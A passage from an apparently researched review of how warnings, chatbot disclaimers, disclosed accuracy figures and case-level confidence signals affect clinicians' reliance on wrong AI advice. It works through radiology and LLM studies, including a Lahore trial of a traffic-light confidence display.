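The video about AI's limitations doesn't seem to have discouraged radiologists from opening the AI's advice either. Those who saw it made only 6% of the correct decisions that radiologists reached without opening the advice. If the seven groups in the two studies were equally large, an even share would have been about 14%.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues think the images, heat maps and suggestions in front of the radiologists outweighed their general attitude to AI. This is plausible, because a suggested rating of 4 gives a radiologist a specific reason to choose 4, and a video about AI's limitations gives no reason to doubt that particular rating.

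But the experiment, which the researchers call a pilot study, was too small to settle the matter. If the 92 radiologists were split evenly among the seven groups, each group had about 13, and a comparison between two groups of that size will usually miss any effect smaller than one standard deviation. Each radiologist also saw only eight wrong suggestions. The article's main text gives neither the group sizes nor the size of the differences, so readers can't tell from it how large a benefit remains possible. The short video had no dramatic effect on radiologists with little experience of AI, but the experiment could easily have missed a reduction in W as modest as the one in Vicente and Matute's pooled results.

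The video also differed from a warning on a screen because it addressed medical AI in general. The radiologists could have accepted all of it without applying it to the system they were about to use. In a closer test, researchers would tell one group that this particular system makes mistakes and give a control group no such warning. Published trials of that kind in clinicians are hard to find.

### Disclaimers on chatbot answers

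Each answer from an LLM can carry a warning that the system is not a doctor or that its advice does not replace a professional opinion. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) surveyed 115 members of the public, mostly from Germany, the UK and Switzerland, on 15 written chatbot answers to questions about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and fever in a child. Seven answers had a disclaimer, and five gave advice that the researchers classed as inaccurate.

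The disclaimers had mixed effects on people's stated willingness to seek a second opinion, which varied between scenarios. The survey could not isolate the disclaimers' influence because it did not show the same answer with and without one. The answers with disclaimers also differed from the others in subject, tone and accuracy, the disclaimers were worded differently, and everyone saw the answers in the same order.

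Even a clear increase in second opinions would have been hard to interpret, because a disclaimer that sends everyone to a doctor, including people given sound advice about heartburn, makes them more cautious without helping them recognise bad advice. Participants did need that help. Depending on the scenario, between 11% and 36% of them agreed that an inaccurate answer was accurate, with the highest figure for a headache with visual disturbance. Denecke and Gabarron classified the answers' accuracy themselves, and no clinician checked their classification.

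Disclaimers might affect doctors differently from patients. A patient who is advised to consult a professional can ask a doctor, but the same advice doesn't help a doctor decide what to do next.

### Two results from other fields

Kupfer and colleagues (2023) studied people who selected job applicants with the help of AI. According to Vicente and Matute's summary of this line of work, telling people about system errors may lead them to verify the AI's suggestions more, but researchers have not clearly shown that it protects their decisions from wrong advice. A radiologist who checks more, by opening more images or clicking on more details, may still reach the same wrong conclusion.

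Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, used a game and a simulated radiology task to test whether explaining an AI's advice reduces over-reliance on it. The explanations didn't reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it. Vicente and Matute also count the study as evidence against warnings, because participants followed wrong recommendations even though they knew that the advice was not always correct and that they could contradict it. This shows that a warning doesn't fully protect people, but the experiment was designed to compare explanations, not to measure the effect of a warning.

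Vicente and Matute report that participants in a study by Vered and colleagues were more reluctant to accept advice when their first impression of the AI was negative. Seeing an AI fail may therefore protect people from wrong advice better than reading a warning, but it may also make them reject good advice.

### Strength, orders and reminders

The warnings that worked differed from those that didn't in several ways at once. Strong wording may make a warning more likely to work, but it isn't required. Kunar and Watson's strong message succeeded where their mild one failed, but Vicente and Matute's warning worked in one of two experiments even though it was also mild, with no capital letters and no claim that errors were frequent.

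Participants in Vicente and Matute's Experiment 2 followed wrong advice less often without being instructed to, so an instruction isn't necessary for this effect. Kunar and Watson introduced a warning and an instruction together, so it remains unknown what an instruction adds to a warning. Testing this would take four groups: one given a neutral description, one a warning, one an instruction, and one both a warning and an instruction.

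The difficulty of the task may matter more than either. In the tissue experiments, people who doubted the AI could tell whether it was right by looking at the colours. The radiologists in Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' study had no such quick check, so if they doubted the AI, they still had to interpret the same difficult image. This would explain why a warning can help laypeople with an easy task but not experts with a hard one. However, none of the researchers varied the difficulty while keeping the warning the same, so the explanation is untested. The studies also differed in participants, wording and size.

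It is also unclear whether the timing or repetition of a warning matters. Kunar and Watson, Vicente and Matute, and Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues all gave their message before the first case and did not repeat it. In Vicente and Matute's Experiment 3, people with AI made more errors on the second five wrong-advice cases than on the first five. They may have forgotten the warning. They may also have been influenced by seeing the AI give the right answer dozens of times, in which case a reminder would have to outweigh their own experience. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by repeating the warning halfway through for some participants.

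Of these features, only the strength of the wording has come close to being tested directly, and that test also changed the instructions. Kunar and Watson's instruction to ignore the software is no use to a hospital that wants its radiologists to use it. A hospital could instead tell them to search the whole image before looking at the marks. The display can enforce this, so radiologists don't have to remember a warning. Kunar and Watson cite an earlier experiment by Kunar in which people missed fewer cancers when the marks appeared after they had examined the mammogram than when the marks were there from the start.

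## Disclosing how accurate the AI is

Clinicians who get only a general warning have to guess how often the AI is wrong. Disclosing its accuracy gives them a figure, such as "90% accurate". But that figure is measured over thousands of patients, so clinicians can't tell from it alone whether the AI is right about the patient they are treating.

### What "90% accurate" means for one patient

Suppose 10,000 people attend cancer screening and 50 of them have cancer, about the rate in ordinary breast screening. An AI checks their images and flags 90% of the people with cancer as suspicious (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the people without cancer unflagged (its specificity).

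| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 995 | 1,040 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 8,955 | 8,960 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The AI classifies 9,000 of the 10,000 people correctly, so its manufacturer can truthfully call it 90% accurate. But only 45 of the 1,040 people it flags have cancer, so its false discovery rate (the share of flags that are wrong) is 95.7%. Five of the 8,960 people it doesn't flag have cancer, so its false omission rate (the share of unflagged people who have cancer) is 0.06%, or about one in 1,800.

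Sensitivity and specificity are hard to apply to a single image because they start from whether the patient has cancer, which the radiologist is trying to find out. The false discovery and false omission rates start from whether the AI flagged the image, and she can see that on the screen.

The AI is usually wrong when it flags an image, so a clinician should expect a false alarm, but it is almost always right when it flags nothing, so a quick look might seem enough. A clinician who knew only that the AI was 90% accurate might think that nine in ten flagged people have cancer, about 20 times the actual rate, and that one in ten unflagged people have it, about 180 times the actual rate.

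Either habit does harm if she takes it too far. The flagged group contains 45 of the 50 cancers, and a flag raises a person's chance of cancer almost ninefold, from 0.5% to 4.3%. A radiologist who dismissed flags because 96% of them are wrong would lose most of the software's benefit. The other five cancers are in the unflagged images, and she has to find them without the software's help. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much she should trust either result, since software that never flagged anyone would miss every cancer and still be 99.5% accurate.

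Researchers who study alarms distinguish *compliance*, how people respond when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, how they respond when it stays silent. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) cites earlier findings that the two are somewhat independent. (Elsewhere in this field, "reliance" usually covers both.) An overall accuracy figure gives people no reason to treat an alarm and a silence differently, although in screening an alarm is far more likely to be wrong. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, which concerns screening mammography, plots false omission rates (the share of silences that are wrong) for invasive cancers on an axis that ends at 0.7%, and false discovery rates (the share of alarms that are wrong) on one that starts at 60%.

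### "20% wrong" and "80% correct"

Vicente and Matute tested accuracy figures in their first experiment, with the same tissue-classification task that they later used for general warnings. The 175 participants were Spanish-speaking university students with an average age of 18.5. All of them read that an AI system would offer recommendations to help doctors classify the samples. Of these, 64 also read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, 52 read that 80% were correct, and 59 got no figure. The AI was wrong on ten of the 60 samples (16.7%), which the researchers rounded to 20% to simplify the message.

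| What the group read | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors when the AI was right | Average estimate of the AI's error rate, after the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | about 2% | 27% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | about 1% | 35% |
| No figure | 29% | about 1% | 22% |

Going by these averages, the "20% wrong" disclosure more than halved how often people accepted wrong advice (W) and barely changed how often they accepted correct advice. But as in the later experiments, people hardly needed the AI, so being more suspicious of it could do little harm.

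Vicente and Matute compared the groups on the first five wrong-advice samples, the last five, and five similar samples after the AI was turned off. The only significant difference was on the last five wrong-advice samples, between people who had read "20% wrong" and people given no figure (p = 0.022, corrected for multiple comparisons). The "80% correct" group did not differ significantly from either of the others, so the tests don't establish the paper's conclusion that emphasising the risk of error protects people better than emphasising accuracy.

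The evidence for an overall effect on W is also borderline. When the researchers analysed all ten wrong-advice samples together and accounted for whether dark or light cells meant disease, the difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068).

A hospital choosing between the two wordings would need to compare "20% wrong" directly with "80% correct". A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations puts the difference at seven percentage points in favor of "20% wrong", with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to 19. The negative wording could therefore be considerably better or slightly worse.

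The figure may have worked by stopping people's trust in the AI from growing. People who saw no figure made more errors on the last five samples with wrong advice than on the first five, perhaps because the AI had been right so often in between. Those who had read "20% wrong" stayed about as cautious as at the start.

Surprisingly, the group given no accuracy figure came closest to estimating the AI's true error rate of 16.7%, yet it followed wrong advice most often. These participants seem to have had a fair idea of how often the AI was wrong, but they gave their estimates at the end, so some may have noticed the errors too late to act on them. People who had read "80% correct" estimated an average error rate of 35%, which is odd, and their answers varied far more than those of the other groups. Perhaps a few of them entered the percentage of correct recommendations by mistake.

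The experiment also can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of a warning, because "20% wrong" also warns people that the AI makes mistakes. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, a general warning with no number reduced W by about 13 points, close to the 16 points here. But the participants were different, and the same warning reduced W much less in their third experiment. To isolate the effect of the number, researchers would need to give one group the figure and tell another only that some recommendations are wrong.

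### Whether the wording matters

Earlier research gives good reason to expect framing to have an effect. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Levin and colleagues in which people rated a medical treatment as more effective when told it had a 50% success rate than when told it had a 50% failure rate. They also cite several studies in which physicians, despite their medical training, were more likely to choose surgery when they saw survival rates instead of death rates.

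Earlier research on automated aids is mixed on whether it matters if accuracy is described as a success rate or an error rate. Vicente and Matute summarise work by Lacson and colleagues in which people used a diagnostic aid to detect a signal letter among other letters. People used the aid differently depending on whether it was described as 80% correct or 20% incorrect. *Communicating the Limitations of AI* (Kim and Song, 2023) used the Desert Survival Problem, in which people choose items that would help them survive in a desert. Some participants read that the AI had 80% accuracy, some read that it had a 20% error rate, and others read nothing about its performance. The two framings produced no detectable difference in trust or acceptance.

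The tasks differ enough to explain the disagreement. People searching for a letter can look again if they doubt the aid, but few can check advice about surviving in a desert. Kim and Song's experiment also divided only 120 participants among the three messages, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Neither task resembles reading a mammogram, which is partly why Vicente and Matute set their experiment in a medical context. Their comparison of the two wordings was inconclusive, so the question is still open.

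Kim and Song did find that people trusted the AI less, and accepted its recommendations less often, when they read either figure than when they read none. By contrast, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports that people doing a deception-detection task trusted the AI's predictions more when they saw any accuracy figure, even 50%, which may be no better than a coin toss for a question with two answers. When the researchers also explained the figure in terms of frequencies, trust fell, and a stated accuracy of 50% had almost the same effect as no figure. A later study of the same kind of task, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), found no significant increase in trust from an accuracy statement and guidelines.

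Perhaps people adjust their trust towards the accuracy figure they are shown. Someone who assumed that the AI was nearly perfect would trust it less after reading "80%", and someone who expected little would trust it more. That doesn't easily explain why a figure of 50% raised trust. People may have taken any figure as a sign that somebody had tested the system properly, whatever the result.

### Stated accuracy and experience

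The best-known experiments on disclosed accuracy are older and concern speed dating. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports experiments with 1,994 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For each of 40 real speed dates, participants read about the date and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

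Some participants got no accuracy figure. The rest each read that the model had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large earlier data set, and saw this figure again with every prediction. Everyone saw the same predictions. After 20 dates, participants saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

Before that screen appeared, people followed the model more often if they had read "90%" or "95%" than if they had read no figure. Reading "60%" or "70%" made little difference. The increase was modest in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), where people given no figure ended up agreeing with the model in about 75% of cases and those given a high figure in about 80%.

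The model's predictions were the same in every group, so a high stated accuracy could only lead people to accept more of them, without helping them identify the wrong ones. Yin and colleagues did not report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people accepted more errors or only more correct predictions, though they probably accepted more of both.

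The model's stated accuracy influenced people less once they had seen its score. It explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before this feedback, and about 1.4% afterwards. The remaining effect was still statistically significant, so He and colleagues go too far in describing it as cancelled out.

Two further experiments varied the model's observed score. Among 757 new participants, reading "90%" instead of "60%" still made a difference after people learned that the model had been right every time, but made no detectable difference after they learned that it had scored 55%. The last experiment, with 1,042 people, used stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, and both the stated figure and the observed score affected how often people followed the model. Yin and colleagues suspect that the stated figure still mattered after a score of 55% in this experiment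 because the gap between the stated accuracies was wider.

The study's exploratory analysis suggests that people compared the model's score with their own and trusted it more if it had done better, except when it scored well below its stated accuracy.

These results apply to clinicians only loosely. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference, but Yin and colleagues acknowledge that much higher stakes, as in medicine, might. Clinicians also rarely see how they and the software have scored. A radiologist who misses a cancer may not learn of it for years, if ever, so experience is unlikely to correct an accuracy figure that is too high.

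In the screening example, the AI produces 995 false alarms for every five cancers it misses. A clinician would learn to doubt the flags, because she would see false alarms every day and could dismiss many of them after a closer look, but almost nothing in her daily work would give her reason to doubt the unflagged images.

Most research since 2019 has also used lay participants. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, combined a stated accuracy with a confidence score for each prediction. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) summarizes early research on AI-assisted decisions as showing that accuracy information can increase reliance. That summary is reasonable for Yin's results with high stated accuracy, but it doesn't fit Kim and Song's experiment.

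### Accepting advice in proportion to the figure

He et al. wondered whether people follow accurate systems too little because they don't understand percentages. In a loan-approval task with 281 participants, they gave some people no information about the system and told others it was 75% accurate. For some of those told the figure, they also explained it with an analogy to something in everyday life that is about as reliable. A second study, with 248 people, tried analogies from several areas of life.

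The explanations did not help participants follow the system when it was right and rely on their own judgment when it was wrong. Participants with weak number skills, who might have gained most from an explanation, showed no significant improvement either. He et al. suspect that participants understood the system's accuracy well enough but overestimated their own.

Even a person who perfectly understands an AI's accuracy may not know which advice to reject. If the AI is 90% accurate, accepting its advice 90% of the time guarantees little about her own accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if an AI is right in two thirds of yes/no cases and a person follows its advice in two thirds of cases, her final accuracy can be anywhere between 33.3% and 100%, depending on which third of the advice she rejects.

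The same reasoning applies to an AI that is right in 90 of 100 yes/no cases. A clinician who accepts 90 outputs and rejects the ten wrong ones gets all 100 cases right. If she rejects ten correct outputs instead, she gets 80 right. If she rejects ten at random, she gets about 82 right on average, fewer than the 90 she would get by accepting everything. Accepting outputs at the AI's accuracy rate is better than accepting them all only if she can also tell which ones to doubt.

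This complicates a proposal by Nina Kottler, a radiologist and the chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies. She told Knowable Magazine that departments should monitor how often each radiologist agrees with the AI. If someone accepts 99 results in 100 from a tool with 95% accuracy, the department should talk to her. That would be justified, because she must have accepted at least four of the five expected errors. But a colleague who accepts 95 in 100 could have accepted all five errors and rejected five correct results, and her acceptance rate would still match the tool's accuracy. A department would have to check a sample of both accepted and rejected results for errors to know which radiologist needed help.

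### What researchers tell clinicians

Hardly any published research shows how disclosing an AI's accuracy affects clinicians' decisions. Very few reader studies, if any, have given an accuracy figure to some clinicians and withheld it from others while keeping everything else the same. None seems to have tested a false discovery or false omission rate this way. Experiments that combine an overall accuracy figure with ratings of individual cases can't isolate the figure's effect.

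Researchers who study automation bias have a reason to withhold the AI's error rate, because disclosing it might change the behaviour they want to measure. In a study described by AuntMinnieEurope, Pesapane's team in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations. The team moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on a scale like BI-RADS without telling the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the advice before making their own judgment, they followed it in 65 of 180 altered cases (36%). Radiologists who knew the true error rate might have followed it less often, but the study had no such group.

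Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, looked for ways to reduce the harm from wrong AI results. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with AI results that the researchers had prepared, 12 of them wrong. The AI sessions differed in whether the AI's results would be kept on file and whether a box marked the suspicious area. The study did not compare radiologists who were given the AI's error rate with radiologists who were not.

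Another experiment suggests that accuracy figures might not fix how radiologists combine the AI's evidence with their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, unlike the deferential readers in the mammography experiments. A high accuracy figure might have corrected that, but it wouldn't correct their other error, which was to treat the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent.

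The second mistake can make two negative readings look safer than they are. Suppose the AI and a radiologist each miss 10% of cancers. If their misses are unrelated, the share of cancers that both miss is only 1%. But a faint cancer in dense tissue may be hard for both to detect, and if the AI tends to miss the same cancers as the radiologist, that share could be as high as 10%. Their separate accuracy figures don't show how much their errors overlap.

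The closest test of disclosing a false omission rate used mock jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people judged a radiologist accused of missing a brain bleed that the AI had also missed. Half sided with the patient, compared with a third when they learned the AI's false omission rate. The experiment also had a cancer version. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports 652 jurors for the brain bleed version and 682 for the cancer version.

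Jurors may have thought it reasonable to trust the AI because its false omission rate was low. The result shows that laypeople can respond to such a rate when they assign blame, but not that a radiologist who knew the rate would have found the bleed. She could even have searched less carefully because the rate was low.

These rates are also easy to misread. The university's article defines the false omission rate as the proportion of AI results that the AI incorrectly flagged as negative, which a reader could take to mean a share of all results. In the screening example that makes little difference, since five in 10,000 results is close to five in 8,960 negative results. A similar mistake with the false discovery rate would matter more, because the 995 false alarms are 96% of the flags but only 10% of all results.

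### Figures that do not travel

An accuracy figure that is correct in one setting can be misleading in another, because the false discovery and false omission rates change with the share of patients who have the disease, even if the software performs the same.

Suppose a hospital moves the AI from screening to a clinic for people with symptoms, where 1,000 of 10,000 patients have cancer. The AI flags 900 people with cancer and 900 without, so half the flags are now right. Among the 8,200 people it leaves unflagged, 100 have cancer. The false omission rate has risen about 22-fold, from 0.06% to 1.2%, even though the AI is still 90% accurate. A radiologist who learned in screening to pass unflagged images quickly would now miss far more cancers.

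Taib and colleagues' cancer-rich set of mammograms is an extreme case. If the software left all 14 of the cancers it missed unmarked, it left only about six healthy images unmarked, so the false omission rate (the share of unmarked images that show cancer) was around 70%. The readers' trust in unmarked images would have been far more reasonable in ordinary screening, where cancer is much rarer.

Sensitivity and specificity can shift as well. Yin and colleagues point out that the data on which developers train and test a model may look very different from the cases it is used on. Their own experiment illustrates the problem. They built four models that achieved the stated accuracies of 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on 500 people, then chose 40 speed dates for which all four made the same predictions. Every model was right on 80% of those 40. The figures participants read were therefore true for the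 500 people, but for the 40 dates "95%" was much too high and "60%" much too low.

Human accuracy also depends on the setting, which matters when a manufacturer quotes results for readers using its software. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares radiologists' decisions on the same 758 examinations, half of them with cancer. Radiologists working without AI flagged 34% in the original screening, where cancer was rare, and 59% in a reader study with a high share of cancers. In the reader study, they found more of the cancers (84% instead of 64%) but correctly cleared fewer of the healthy cases (67% instead of 96%). A hospital relying on the reader-study figures would therefore overestimate the share of cancers radiologists find in screening and underestimate the share of healthy cases they clear.

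A hospital could avoid some of these problems by measuring the rates on its own patients and reporting them separately for flagged and unflagged images, preferably as counts. "Of 1,000 people with a flag, 43 had cancer" is harder to misread than "90% accurate". The false omission rate would be expensive to measure because, with one cancer in 1,800 unflagged images, a hospital would need to follow tens of thousands of people to estimate it with any precision. A software update could then make the result obsolete.

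Local figures are still averages over easy and difficult images. Kottler argues that radiologists need to know when a tool tends to fail, not just that it is 95% accurate. Her example is a tool that is wrong on 30% of scans if the patient moved. If one patient in ten moved and the tool was 95% accurate overall, it would be right on 70% of the blurred scans and about 98% of the rest. A radiologist who knew only the overall figure would have no reason to check the blurred scans more carefully.

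## Reliability ratings for the individual case

A case-level reliability rating varies from one output to the next, so it can change which outputs a radiologist checks as well as how much she checks in general. An overall accuracy figure can only change how much she checks.

Suppose an LLM answers 1,000 clinical questions and gets 800 right. A second program rates each answer's chance of being right as 95%, 80% or 60%.

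| Rating | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share actually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 60 | 90% |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 90 | 70% |
| 60% | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |

A doctor has time to check 100 of these 1,000 answers thoroughly. If she knows only that the LLM is 80% accurate and checks 100 at random, she will find about 20 of the 200 errors. If she checks the 100 answers with the lowest ratings, she will find 50.

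### Calibration

Ratings are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of answers rated 80% are right. The ratings in the table are miscalibrated because they are too high in every group. A doctor who did not check any of the answers rated 95% would expect to miss 30 errors but would miss 60.

These ratings are still useful because the lower-rated answers are wrong more often. A program that put "80%" on all 1,000 answers would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the doctor choose which ones to check. Miscalibration is also easier to fix. With enough cases whose true answers are known, the developer can relabel "95%" as "90%", but relabelling does not help if right and wrong answers get about the same rating.

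A rating calibrated on one group of patients can be badly wrong for another. In the earlier example of an AI that moves from screening to a clinic for people with symptoms, a "50%" label on each flag would be calibrated in the clinic but not in screening, where only about 4% of the flags were right.

Some detection software already displays a score, but it usually measures how suspicious a region looks rather than how likely the output is to be right. A very low suspicion score implies high confidence that there is nothing to find. The cancers that Lunit missed in Taib and colleagues' study scored below its threshold of 10, so readers got the same reassurance about them as about healthy tissue.

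### A traffic light for ChatGPT's advice

The simplest ways to rate an LLM's answer are to ask the model how confident it is or to repeat the question several times and see whether the answer changes. Neither method catches an error that the model makes confidently every time. MIT News describes research that instead measures how much similar LLMs disagree with one another.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a traffic-light signal, built from several models' ratings, on 72 doctors in Lahore, Pakistan. Participants needed at least ten hours of training in using LLMs. In an earlier Lahore trial, doctors with AI training still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors, NEJM Clinician reports.

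Each doctor worked through six vignettes and could choose whether to consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. They randomly assigned the doctors to see the recommendations either alone or with two additions: ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, and a numerical rating of the particular recommendation, with a coloured light.

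The trial's registration, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva reproduces, sets out how the light was to work. Three LLMs from different companies (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1) would each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average would determine the colour:

- Red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy.
- Orange if it was at or above the benchmark accuracy but below 100%.
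- Green only if it was 100%.

If the benchmark accuracy were 90%, for example, ratings of 95%, 95% and 75% would average 88% and turn the light red. Green required ratings of 100% from all three models, so a single rating of 99% would turn a green light orange. The display kept a standard safety warning even when the light was green.

Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed them, and for sensible next steps. The final diagnosis counted most, with 18 points for the best answer and 9 for a reasonable one, according to Syfrah (2026), another copy of the registration. Qazi and colleagues report that the doctors given the accuracy figure and the light scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9; P = 0.016).

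This is better evidence than most research on warnings and accuracy figures provides, because the researchers tested doctors and gave a randomly chosen control group the same advice without the remedy. The confidence interval is wide, though, so the true benefit could be anything from barely noticeable to large.

### One average for six cases

The 7.6 points are an average over the vignettes with wrong advice and those with right advice, and very different combinations of effects could produce it. The table shows three possibilities and what each would mean in a clinic where 5% of the advice was wrong, if the effects on each type of case stayed the same.

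| Change in score when the advice was wrong | Change in score when the advice was right | Average in the trial (half the advice wrong) | Average with 5% of the advice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |
| +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +0.8 |
| +18.2 | −3 | +7.6 | −1.9 |

In the last row, the light has a net benefit in the trial but does net harm in the clinic. A loss of about 0.8 points on the cases with right advice would be enough to cancel the benefit there. The composite score also makes it hard to estimate how often doctors accepted wrong advice (W), because a doctor can gain points by listing more relevant findings and still name the wrong disease. The registration lists the accuracy of the final diagnosis as a secondary outcome. Splitting that outcome by whether the advice was right would give much closer estimates of W and C.

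The light's errors would also be more of a problem if wrong advice were rarer than in the trial. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. When half the advice is wrong, as in the trial, about nine in ten red lights are justified. When 5% is wrong, 1,000 recommendations produce 40 justified red lights and 95 false alarms, so a doctor who investigates a red light will usually find nothing wrong. She might reasonably start to ignore it, even though advice marked red is about six times as likely as average to be wrong.

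According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the researchers also planned to compare how well the display worked under different colours of light. If the display helps doctors decide which advice to check, it should help most when the light is red. If doctors improved just as much under orange lights, the display may only have made them more suspicious of all the advice. Because half the advice was wrong, showing an orange light for every case might also have raised scores.

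The study also included more doctors than planned, which calls for some caution. The registration still gave a target of 50 when it was last updated in March 2026, but the preprint that Qazi and colleagues posted on June 2 reported 72. Neither the registration nor the preprint's abstract explains the increase. If more doctors simply volunteered, it does no harm. But if researchers decide to recruit more people after looking at their results, a significant difference is more likely to arise by chance, and the usual P-value overstates the evidence.

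Nothing indicates that this happened in Lahore, but the extra doctors did make the estimate more precise. With 50 doctors and the same average difference, the confidence interval would have run from about 0.1 to 15.1, barely excluding zero.

### Which part of the display helped

The treated doctors saw both the accuracy figure and the light, so the trial can't show what either would do alone. It therefore isn't evidence that disclosing an AI's accuracy protects doctors. To separate the two effects, researchers would need two more groups, one shown only the accuracy figure and one shown only the light.

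The light seems the more likely cause. ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy described its performance on standard datasets, while its advice in the trial was right only half the time. Unless the benchmark figure was very low, it overstated the accuracy of the advice doctors saw, and it didn't show them which three recommendations were wrong. But the benchmark figure may have made the light easier to interpret, because a rating of 85% looks reassuring by itself but less so alongside a benchmark accuracy of 90%.

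### Errors that models share

Planted errors probably make a light like this look better than it would be in practice. When researchers insert a mistake into an LLM's recommendation, the result is advice the model might not have given. When the same model rates that advice, it may well favour a different diagnosis, and so may the other two models. It is much harder for a model to spot its own errors.

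Suppose GPT-5.1 mistakes a rare disease for a common one and rates its answer at 95%. If the other two models identify the rare disease and each rate GPT-5.1's answer at 40%, the average is 58% and the light turns red. If they make the same mistake and also give 95%, the average is 95%. If the benchmark accuracy is 90%, the doctor then sees an orange light, as she would for most correct advice.

How well the light works on real errors therefore depends on how often the models make the same ones. Models from different companies learn from many of the same textbooks and articles, so they probably share some errors. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined the common practice of using LLMs to judge the output of AI systems and concluded that agreement among the judges is not a reliable sign of a correct answer. This is compatible with the MIT research, because disagreement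 between models can still be a good reason to check an answer.

Averaging also hides useful disagreement between models. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 64% average 88%, the same as three ratings of 88%, but a doctor might want to know that one model's rating was much lower than the others.

Researchers could measure the light's accuracy without recruiting doctors. They could collect wrong answers that GPT-5.1 gave by itself on cases with an established diagnosis, have the three models rate them alongside its correct answers, and count how many of each got each colour. A hospital would have to repeat the test whenever one of the models changed, because a new version can be wrong about different cases.

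### A convincing signal on a wrong answer

A green light on a wrong answer could do more harm than no light at all if doctors are less careful when they see green. The Lahore rule made green hard to obtain, which limits this danger but also means that few correct recommendations would get a green light.

The closest evidence from clinicians concerns citations. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested an LLM system called CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to sources. The 46 participants were dermatology physicians from 21 countries, and almost half had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answers, including errors it had made itself, with their sources. Participants judged whether each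 source supported the answer and then gave a final answer.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with CORA. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought at least one source supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. But those percentages imply that about 11 of CORA's 24 wrong answers appeared to have support, so a warning based on missing support would have missed almost half the errors.

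The physicians changed their minds far more readily when they saw support, whether CORA was right or wrong.

| Physician's view of the sources | Adopted CORA's right answer after a wrong first answer | Gave up a right first answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

If we treat these percentages as C and W for cases of disagreement, d′ is about 0.3 when a source seemed supportive and about 1.0 when none did. These estimates are rough because wrong advice was rare, but they suggest that physicians could hardly tell CORA's right answers from its wrong ones once they saw support.

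Chanda and colleagues call this a key safety risk, but the opposite mistake was more common. In 61 cases, physicians whose first answer was wrong failed to adopt CORA's right answer. In only 17 did they give up a right answer when CORA was wrong. If they had always taken CORA's answer in the 219 cases the table covers, they would have been right in 171 instead of 141. A remedy that made these physicians more suspicious of CORA could easily have lowered their accuracy.

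The experiment doesn't establish that the sources caused physicians to follow wrong answers. The researchers did not vary the sources at random, and the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to read a source as supporting it, even though physicians were instructed above every rating to judge the source separately from the answer. The wrong answers with apparent support may also have been the more plausible ones, which would have misled physicians even without citations.

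A physician can also read a citation and discover that it doesn't support the answer, but a green light or a score of 97% gives her nothing to examine. Such a rating might persuade her less than a citation, or it might persuade her just as much and be harder to recognize as wrong. Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment with confidence scores used lay participants. The readers in Taib and colleagues' study were clinicians, but everyone who had AI saw its scores, so the results don't show what the scores added. Trials that show a confidence score to some clinicians and withhold it from others, with everything else the same, are hard to find.

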